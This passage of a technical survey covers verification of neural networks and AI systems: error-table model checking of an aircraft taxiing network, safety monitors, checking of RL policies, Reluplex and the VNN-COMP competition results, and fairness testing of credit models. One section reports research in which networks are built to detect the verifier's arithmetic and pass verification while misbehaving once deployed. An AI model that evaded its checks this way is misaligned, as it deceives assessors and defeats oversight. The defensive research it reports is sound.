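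Besides causing inconvenient extra handovers, fog can make the network's estimates wrong without triggering the guard. At each step, the Markov chain draws a new error from the table regardless of whether the previous estimate was wrong, so it underestimates how often the network makes several consecutive errors in the same direction.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Each entry in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images. To account for this, the researchers used a tool called FACT, which takes the counts instead of the percentages and calculates a confidence interval for the final probability. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% and plotted them on scales that run to 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. FACT is much slower than PRISM and could not complete the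 analysis for horizons longer than four steps within two hours.

These intervals leave out mistakes that never occurred in the test images. For instance, the network never classed a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. That is small for one estimate, but it matters if the provider needs to show a failure probability of one in a million.

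A confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of test images, but not for a test set photographed in the wrong conditions. If nobody took pictures in snow, neither the table nor the interval contains any information about snow. Pasareanu suggests using detectors for unfamiliar inputs as additional guards, and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case. A system that fails in average conditions is therefore not ready, but one that passes may still fail in unusual conditions.

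The bands introduce a further error. In the companion paper's model, an aircraft with a "straight" heading that is told to go straight stays in its band indefinitely. But "straight" includes a heading of 11 degrees to the right, at which a real aircraft drifts almost 2 metres sideways for every 10 metres it travels. On the other hand, a single turn moves the modelled aircraft across a whole band. The calculated probability can therefore be too low or too high, and a provider should not present it as an upper limit.

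Narrower bands would reduce this error, but they require more data. If the table covers position and heading together, five position bands and three headings make 15 combinations, with an average of 740 test images each. With 101 position bands there would be 303 combinations and about 37 images each, so the entries would be much less certain. Narrower bands also increase the number of states in the model.

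### Separating bright from dark

One way to handle changing conditions is to build a separate table for each condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Its errors in the dark were also lopsided. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network reported a left heading 621 times and the correct state 499 times. In bright images, these counts were 44 and 964. So in the dark the controller would keep turning a well-placed aircraft to the right.

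In this study, a scenario is a fixed number of steps in one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. The table below gives the probability of an error over two scenarios in a row. The aircraft starts centred and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation takes the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
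| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data, with lighting drawn at random at each step | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator with only that figure might reject the system altogether, whereas the separate figures suggest restricting it to good light. That restriction needs its own monitor, human or automated, to recognise when the light is no longer good.

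To combine scenarios, the researchers first summarise each one. For every starting state, the summary records the probability b of an error during the scenario, and a table A of the probabilities that the aircraft finishes in each possible state without an error. Two scenarios in a row then have the error probability b₁ + A₁b₂, because the aircraft either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second from wherever it ended up. The summaries for bright and dark light took about 80 seconds in total to compute, and after that any sequence takes almost no time to analyse. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

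A provider can also set a maximum acceptable probability of error, and the method uses the same summaries to find the starting positions from which the system stays within that limit.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that limits the risk in every scenario. If the condition holds at the start of any scenario, the probability of an error is at most ε, and if the aircraft finishes without an error, the condition holds again. The probability of an error over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light alone, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of about 10% for ten scenarios. For an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 77% after only four scenarios. The rule is sound but can greatly overstate the risk,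 so a high limit does not show that the actual risk is high.

The method still treats lighting as either bright or dark, so it cannot represent dusk. It also assumes that the probability of each estimate depends only on the condition and the band. Watson and colleagues recommend taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are high-level abstractions.

### Deriving what the network must get right

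A different approach uses no error rates at all. In the companion paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues model only the controller and the aircraft, and allow the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They then derive the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the aircraft safe. "Weakest" means least demanding. If M is the model of controller and aircraft, P the safety property and A the weakest assumption, then for every possible perception component N:

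M combined with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A

The derivation starts with a check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. Any error found here is a fault in the controller or in the model of the aircraft, and the engineers can fix it without changing the network. TaxiNet's controller passed this check. Next, the software explores every possible sequence of estimates and marks the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. It then works backwards and also marks the states from which no later estimates can prevent either failure. The sequences of estimates that avoid all the marked states form the assumption.

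In operation the system does not know the aircraft's true position, so the researchers also derived a version that refers only to the estimates. With three position bands, it is a small state machine that can run as a monitor. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and the first estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is now in the right-hand band and pointing at the edge, so the next command must be a left turn. Only three of the nine possible estimates produce one:

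- right-hand band, heading right (the truth)
- right-hand band, heading straight
- centre band, heading right

If the network outputs any of the other six, the monitor stops the system before the controller can act on the estimate. Developers can also use the list to see which mistakes are harmless, and test the network on single images against a looser standard that allows them. Boeing was using such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

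The guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one because it doesn't depend on the test images. It covers fog, snow and a dirty lens, provided the models of the aircraft and controller are accurate, the aircraft starts where the monitor assumes, and stopping is safe. For some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough, so the monitor would need a second sensor.

The drawback is that the monitor often stops the system. From the centre, the network's mistakes cause a right turn 29.4% of the time, as calculated above. At the error rates printed in the paper, the next estimate then fails to produce the necessary left turn about 26% of the time, so this route alone leads to a stop within two estimates in about 7.6% of runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of a stop for two versions of the network. For both, it approached 100% as the run grew longer, though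 more slowly for the more accurate version. The monitor keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, but an aircraft that is almost certain to stop on a long run has little practical use.

The study also tested finer position bands. With three bands, the model of controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states, while the assumption had 301 and took 82 seconds to generate. The model grows roughly with the square of the number of bands, but the monitor that has to run on board grows linearly.

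This pessimistic method also suits the refund agent. An engineer can model an order as requested, approved or refunded, and allow the agent to call any tool at any time. The model checker then finds the counterexample "request, refund". The weakest assumption is that the agent makes no refund call before approval, and a program in front of the payment tool can enforce it without any knowledge of the language model. For more complex duties, the assumption is harder to find, and Pasareanu lists assumptions for language models as a topic for future work.

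### Checking a policy from reinforcement learning

TaxiNet only estimates a position, which conventional code uses to decide how to steer, whereas in reinforcement learning the learned component makes the decisions. A network tries actions in a simulated environment, receives rewards for good results, and learns a policy, which selects an action in each state. If the simulated environment has a finite model, the checker can run the network in each state and record the action it selects, so it doesn't need a table of the network's errors.

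The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which resembles a Markov chain except that the probabilities of the next state also depend on the action. Engineers can check the whole process, with every action allowed in every state. But *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that the results then only bound what any policy could do and don't describe the trained policy, and that the full model exhausts the computer's memory sooner.

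*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds only the part of the model that the policy uses. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. Each state then has exactly one action, so the result is a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm calculates the probability that the property holds. The network can be large because the tool runs it only once per state.

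A later paper with the same short title, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), applies the tool to the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9. Each year, the policy chooses no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge, within a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and almost 51 million transitions. The policy reaches 27,856 of the states (18%) and 227,468 of the transitions (less than half a per cent).

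Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55%, which would comply with a rule that limits it to 5%. But the full model was still small enough to check, and checking it showed that the best possible policy avoids failure altogether. The trained policy also almost never used up its budget, which suggests that it spends too little on repairs. A provider who reports only that the policy meets the 5% limit would leave out that a much safer policy exists.

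The figures describe an artificial example, since Gross invented many of the bridges' deterioration rates. The model also assumes that inspectors always rate the bridges correctly, although real inspectors often disagree by several points. If the network chooses repairs that the budget cannot cover, the simulator substitutes the first affordable option on its list, which is to do nothing. The result therefore applies to the network together with this substitution rule, and a city that handled unaffordable choices differently would need to run the check again.

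The saving is smaller in some models. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from about 17,000 patient records and has 717 states. The policy reaches all of them, but the number of transitions falls from 112,821 to 35,045. In this model, the probability of survival ranges from 63.3% to 87.51% across all possible policies, and the trained policy achieves the maximum.

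Despite this perfect result, the policy may be poor. Gross found that in 93.4% of states the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, not the patient's present condition. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose. This works in the model, whose probabilities reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012, but it could fail where doctors dose differently. The model checker correctly calculated the probability of survival within the model, but it could not detect whether the policy depended on a habit in the old data. The sepsis model's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

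COOL-MC also requires the policy to have a finite list of actions, so developers must divide continuous doses into levels. The original version follows only the action with the highest probability, which gives misleading results for a policy that chooses randomly among several actions. The 2024 paper on stochastic policies addresses that case. The policy must also be memoryless, so its action can depend only on the present state. Developers can add parts of the history to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of states.

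A language-model agent responds to the whole conversation, so almost every conversation would be a separate state. Wang and Wei's ProbGuard avoids this by grouping similar situations, but as with the TaxiNet table, its probabilities are only as reliable as the recordings they come from.

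## Proving properties of a neural network with SMT solving and related methods

The error table for the taxiing aircraft describes what the network did on 11,108 images. An SMT solver can establish what a network does on every input in a range, including untested inputs, because it analyses the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its outputs. This requires the network's parameters, so it does not work on a black box. The engineer must also be able to describe the range of inputs with equations and inequalities.

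### From a network to a formula

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its parameters, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. Verification research concentrates on networks that use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear function, which is easy to analyse.

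The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the output y must never be negative. The engineer joins four sets of constraints into one formula:

- **Permitted inputs:** 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- **Units:** s = max(0, x1 + x2) and d = max(0, x1 − x2)
- **Output:** y = s − d
- **Negation of the property:** y < 0

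Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property is proved.

Interval arithmetic is a quick way to attempt the proof. It calculates the smallest and largest value of each part separately. Here s is between 0 and 2 and d is between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the smallest s with the largest d. No input produces both, since s is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then d is also 0.

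The solver gets an exact answer by splitting into cases. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so s always equals x1 + x2. The difference x1 − x2 can have either sign, which leaves two cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, then y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

Neither case allows a negative y, so the property holds.

Now suppose someone claims that y is at most 1.5. The solver replaces the last constraint with y > 1.5 and finds a solution at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, where y is 2. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network on that input.

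Each unit that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. Practical verifiers therefore need to avoid examining most cases.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that handles ReLU units directly, and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, its developers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak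 or strong turn left or right.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with trial values that may violate some constraints, including the ReLU equations, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing that unit five times. It also narrows the range of each variable as it searches, which often shows that a unit must be active or inactive. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, this narrowing often determined which case applied to each of the others.

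Reluplex solved all eight simple problems in a test with a four-hour limit per problem, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Among general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three.

The researchers then checked ten properties that concern the system's purpose. For example, they proved that none of the 42 networks they tested advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Other properties took much longer to check. One, about a distant, slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computing in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. In another case, Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours, an input for which a network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned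 to retrain the network.

One property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later judged the violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be reasonable, but if developers can freely relax a requirement after seeing a counterexample, they can make any failed proof count as a pass.

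Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing that ReLU networks can encode a well-known class of logic puzzles. For example, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if any of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0, so a single ReLU can compute "or". Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Every verifier is therefore likely to be slow on some networks, though trained networks are often easier than the worst case.

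Several of the same researchers followed Reluplex with Marabou (2019), which accepts more kinds of network and can divide the work among several processors. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes each. These include the property about strong turns that Reluplex could not settle in 2017.

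### Calculating bounds before splitting

The most successful tools now calculate bounds for the whole network first and split only when the bounds are too loose. They use straight lines instead of plain intervals. In the small example, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z), so the verifier can replace the second ReLU with it:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

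This bound is better than the −1 from interval arithmetic because the line keeps part of the unit's dependence on the inputs. It still does not prove that y is at least 0, so the verifier splits the second unit into its active and inactive cases. In each case the ReLU is itself a straight line, and the lower bound rises to 0, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, the verifier splits one unit into two cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It discards any case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the remaining cases again. This procedure is called branch and bound. When a network has only a few inputs, some tools divide the input range instead of splitting units.

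The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. When the calculation uses a line as a lower bound on a ReLU, the line's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to make the final bound as tight as possible. It also adjusts a second set of numbers (the β) to include the conditions from earlier splits, such as x1 ≥ x2, in the bound. Graphics processors can do these calculations quickly and for many cases at once.

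SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competitor in the 2026 competition, uses the same software library for its bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap gives some idea of how much splitting contributes, although part of it arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, calculates similar bounds but keeps the search scheme of an SMT solver. One part assigns each unit a true-or-false variable for whether it is active, and chooses values for these variables. Another part calculates bounds to check whether the choices made so far are still possible. If they are not, NeuralSAT identifies which choices caused the contradiction and records a new rule, such as "units 3 and 17 are never both active". The search then skips every later case with that combination, whereas plain branch and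 bound can reach the same contradiction repeatedly. α,β-CROWN now has a related technique that derives extra constraints from its search.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The participating teams vote on which sets of problems go into the main ("regular") track, and the rest form an extended track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an edition with 16 regular and 9 extended sets. The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended sets, and 13 tools took part.

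The table covers the regular track. "Solved" is the share of all problems for which the tool gave an accepted proof or counterexample. For 2025, the number in brackets is the count of wrong answers when the organisers checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Place 2025 | Solved 2025 | Wrong 2025 | Place 2026 | Solved 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 0 (0) | 1 | 94% | 1 |
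| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 0 (2) | 3 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 5 (17) | 4 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 0 (19) | 5 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 2 (20) | 6 | 53% | 1 |
| nnenum | 6 | 59% | 0 (0) | 11 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 53% | 55 (437) | 12 | 17% | 2 |

The two years used different problems, so a lower percentage in 2026 does not mean a tool became worse. The teams can also tune their tools for each set of problems, so a company that applies the same tool to its own network may get weaker results. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say their tool needs no tuning.

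Most networks in the competition have at most a few million parameters, but the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. The 2026 results of α,β-CROWN show that size alone does not determine how hard a problem is.

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for chatbot messages (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
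| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most units fixed as active or inactive, so few units need to be split into cases. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they contain operations that cannot be expressed as a few linear pieces.

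Tools solved 36 problems for the traffic-sign classifiers, all by finding counterexamples. No tool in either year proved a robustness property for any of these classifiers, although one of them recognises 96% of German test signs correctly. The problems involve only three images per network, so they do not show how common such failures are.

A high score is not always good evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, far more than the overall winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. Some of ACT's proofs could therefore be false even though no other tool produced a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

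### What the proofs cover

Most proofs in the competition concern local robustness. Such a proof shows that the network's answer for one input, such as a test image, stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. It does not show that the answer is correct, and it does not cover images outside that range.

Developers can repeat the proof for every image in a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary accuracy was 84% and certified accuracy was 66% with changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels had an ordinary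 accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 35%. Training for robustness to larger changes therefore lowers accuracy even on the original images. A provider could use certified accuracy as one of its robustness thresholds under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but it would have to choose both the maximum permitted change, ε, and the required percentage of certified images.

A property can be closer to a real requirement when the network's inputs are physical quantities. For example, the rule "if the other aircraft is far away and slow, the advice must meet this condition" translates directly into ranges of distance and speed. Rules like this don't translate into ranges of pixel values for networks that take camera images, such as TaxiNet.

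One way around this is to train a second network to generate images from a few meaningful numbers, then verify the two networks together. The competition's taxiing problems use this method. The inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the chosen ranges, but not every image the camera can take.

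Text raises the same difficulty. SafeNLP, the set of chatbot problems in the table, checks small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a larger language model. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each test sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around these points. The property holds if the classifier is right everywhere in the box. In 2026 it held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

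These results are hard to interpret in terms of actual messages. A box contains many points that match no sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to any message a person could write. A customer's message may fall outside the box even if it means the same thing as a sentence inside it, and then the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

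### Differences between the proof and the running network

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store the sum. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often change the order of additions to save time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

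Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic while the deployed network produces outputs outside those bounds, which makes the proof worthless. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that bounds on the deployed network's output are significantly harder to compute.

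Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so these attacks matter most when an assessor does not trust the supplier. A dishonest supplier could submit a network that passes verification but misbehaves on the customer's hardware.

Smaller differences also occur without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. This was most visible in SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50 properties, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. When the organisers checked without tolerance, they accepted all of these answers, although the proofs contradict the counterexamples. With a tolerance of one millionth, they counted all 30 proofs as wrong.

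Developers can often guard against ordinary rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter property, for example that the aircraft stays within 7.99 metres of the centre line instead of 8. The margin must be larger than the rounding error, which can be very large in a network built to exploit rounding.

Verifiers are also complex programs and have bugs. The most extreme case in 2026 was Agate, an early version of a new tool, which gave 955 wrong answers. Its developer attributed them to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch because the organisers run the network on each reported counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because it provides no input on which to run the network.

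Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches for the smallest and largest outputs, and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On SafeNLP in 2025, almost half of its "holds" answers were wrong under the more tolerant check. NNV can calculate exact bounds, but for larger networks it also has a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An assessor who receives a result marked "verified" needs to know which method produced it.

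### Making the answers checkable

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the reported input, preferably on the hardware that will be used in operation. Since 2026 the competition has required the input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Confirmed counterexamples can also serve as test inputs for later versions of the network.

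Proofs need more work to guard against rounding error. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a guarantee. A stricter method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. This protects against rounding in the verifier, but Szász and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily cover rounding in the deployed network, which may perform the operations in a different order.

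Other researchers include the deployed network's arithmetic in their analysis. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) takes this approach, and it cites a verifier designed to be sound for floating-point networks and a robustness checker with a formal proof of correctness.

A proof certificate reduces the need to trust the verifier. It lists the cases and the calculation that settles each one, so that a separate and much simpler program can check them. For the small network above, the certificate would contain two entries:

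- **x1 ≥ x2:** y = 2·x2 and x2 ≥ 0, which contradicts y < 0.
- **x1 < x2:** y = x1 + x2, x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, which also contradicts y < 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is right. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cases. Certificates for larger networks can be very long. Reluplex, for example, needed 1.5 million splits for a single property across the ACAS Xu networks. NeuralSAT's developers and others have published methods for producing certificates, but the competition does not yet require them. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

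Certificates are becoming more useful as AI writes more of the software. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 without a wrong answer, under the direction of two researchers over two months. With a certificate, an assessor would not have to decide how much to trust code that no person may have read closely. The certificate would cover only the formula, so someone must still confirm that the formula describes the network in use.

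### Large language models

No current verifier can prove a useful property of a complete large language model. Such models can have more than a million times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the competition, which belong to the same family of networks. The designers of those transformers made them easy to analyse by using only two or three layers and replacing one of the standard steps with a simpler calculation. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 62% of the properties within the 100-second time limit, for changes of one brightness level per pixel.

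The difficulty comes partly from the attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of a transformer's input influences the others. It multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so splitting a unit into two cases no longer makes the calculation linear. The verifier has to use looser bounds, which get looser with each layer. NeuralSAT's developers published a first step towards bounds for large GPT models in September 2026.

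Even with better bounds, stating the property would remain a problem. "No refund before approval" concerns a sequence of messages and tool calls, and the permitted inputs include anything a customer might write. No one knows how to describe that set with inequalities on the model's inputs. A proof that the answer stays the same under tiny numerical changes to one message would provide almost no evidence that the system follows the refund rule.

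A shop that buys access to a model also lacks the parameters that a verifier needs. The shop can still verify a small classifier that screens messages, or use a solver to check the agent's recorded actions against its policy.

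## Testing stated properties on generated inputs

A lender with only black-box access to a credit-scoring model cannot use a solver to prove that the model obeys a rule, but it can run the model on thousands of invented applicants and check all the outputs against the rule. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so providers of such models will have to test them against preset thresholds once the postponed duties apply.

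### Generator, property and shrinking

*Compositional Generator Equivalence (Extended Version)* (Vandikas, Sotoudeh and Chechik, 2026) divides a property-based test into three parts. The generator produces random inputs. For a credit model, it might draw an age, an income and a list of past loans. A checking program decides whether the model's answer satisfies the property. If it does not, the shrinker looks for a simpler input that also fails.

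Suppose the tool finds a 47-year-old applicant with three loans and an income of $63,412 whose score drops when her income rises. The shrinker removes one loan and repeats the test. If the score still drops, the shrinker keeps the simpler applicant. Otherwise, it restores the loan and tries another change. It stops when every change it can make removes the failure. The developer may end up with an applicant who has one loan and no other history, which suggests that the fault involves loans. Keles and colleagues point out that the result is usually only a local minimum, so a quite different and even simpler failing input may exist.

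A shrinker that works independently of the generator can also produce impossible inputs, for example by reducing the applicant's age to 18 while leaving her 20 years of employment unchanged. Hypothesis, the main property-based testing tool for Python, avoids this by simplifying the random choices that produced the input and rerunning the generator with them. The simplified applicant therefore obeys the same rules as the original.

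### Three properties of a credit model

Nobody knows the correct score for an invented applicant, so a tester cannot compare the model's answer with the right one. What the tester can state is how the answers to two related inputs should compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define such a metamorphic relation as an implication: if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. For a credit model M and two applications x and x′, three useful relations are:

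1. If x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, then M(x) = M(x′).
2. If x′ has a higher income than x and is otherwise identical, then M(x′) ≥ M(x).
3. If the lender submits the same file of applications in a different order, every applicant gets the same score as before.

The third relation fails if the software rescales each income relative to the applications before it in the file. It can also fail if a language model reads all the applications together.

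The second relation is called monotonicity, and its exact wording matters. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give a small decision tree that sets the size of a loan from an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, and the length of their current contract:

| Contract length | Income below 30 | Income 30 to below 50 | Income 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
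| Below 10 | no loan | high | high |
| 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

For a given contract length, a higher income never reduces the loan, so the tree satisfies the relation above, which Sharma and Wehrheim call weak monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires the same even when all the other details differ. The tree violates it, because an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9 gets a high loan, while one with 40 and 15 gets a medium loan. Few lenders would want the strong version, because income would then outrank every other consideration, including debt.

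### Which kind of discrimination the first property detects

The first property is close to the US legal concept of disparate treatment, in which a lender treats someone differently because of a protected attribute. A test that changes only the recorded attribute, often called a flip test, detects any effect of that attribute on the decision, whether or not the developer intended it.

The flip test misses disparate impact, where a rule that never mentions the attribute still puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a model ignores sex but rejects everyone with a recent gap in employment. If more women than men have such gaps, the model rejects more women, but changing the sex on an application doesn't change the decision. Any model that does not receive the attribute passes the flip test, even if it uses a postcode that largely reveals an applicant's race. To find disparate impact, testers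 have to compare approval rates between groups of realistic applicants. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that tests of this kind typically report individual violations without measuring disparities between groups. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which popular tests fail to prevent discriminatory behaviour.

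How much this gap matters under US lending law is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations, one of them the National Urban League, challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, so a lender there needs the group comparison as well as the flip test.

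Averages can also hide large effects on individuals. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Changing the recorded race from Black to white raised the predicted probability by 3 percentage points on average, but a statistical model of extreme values gave an estimated largest increase of about 42 points in 1,000 such cases. Retraining the network with a common method for reducing bias lowered a standard average measure of unfairness from 0.05 to 0.02, but raised the expected largest increase in 2,000 cases from 47 to 81 points. A provider that reports only the average would present the retrained network as an improvement.

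Few developers seem to run fairness tests. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined 11 open-source machine-learning projects and found that 6% of testing in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision concerned bias and fairness.

### MLCheck: using a solver to choose the tests

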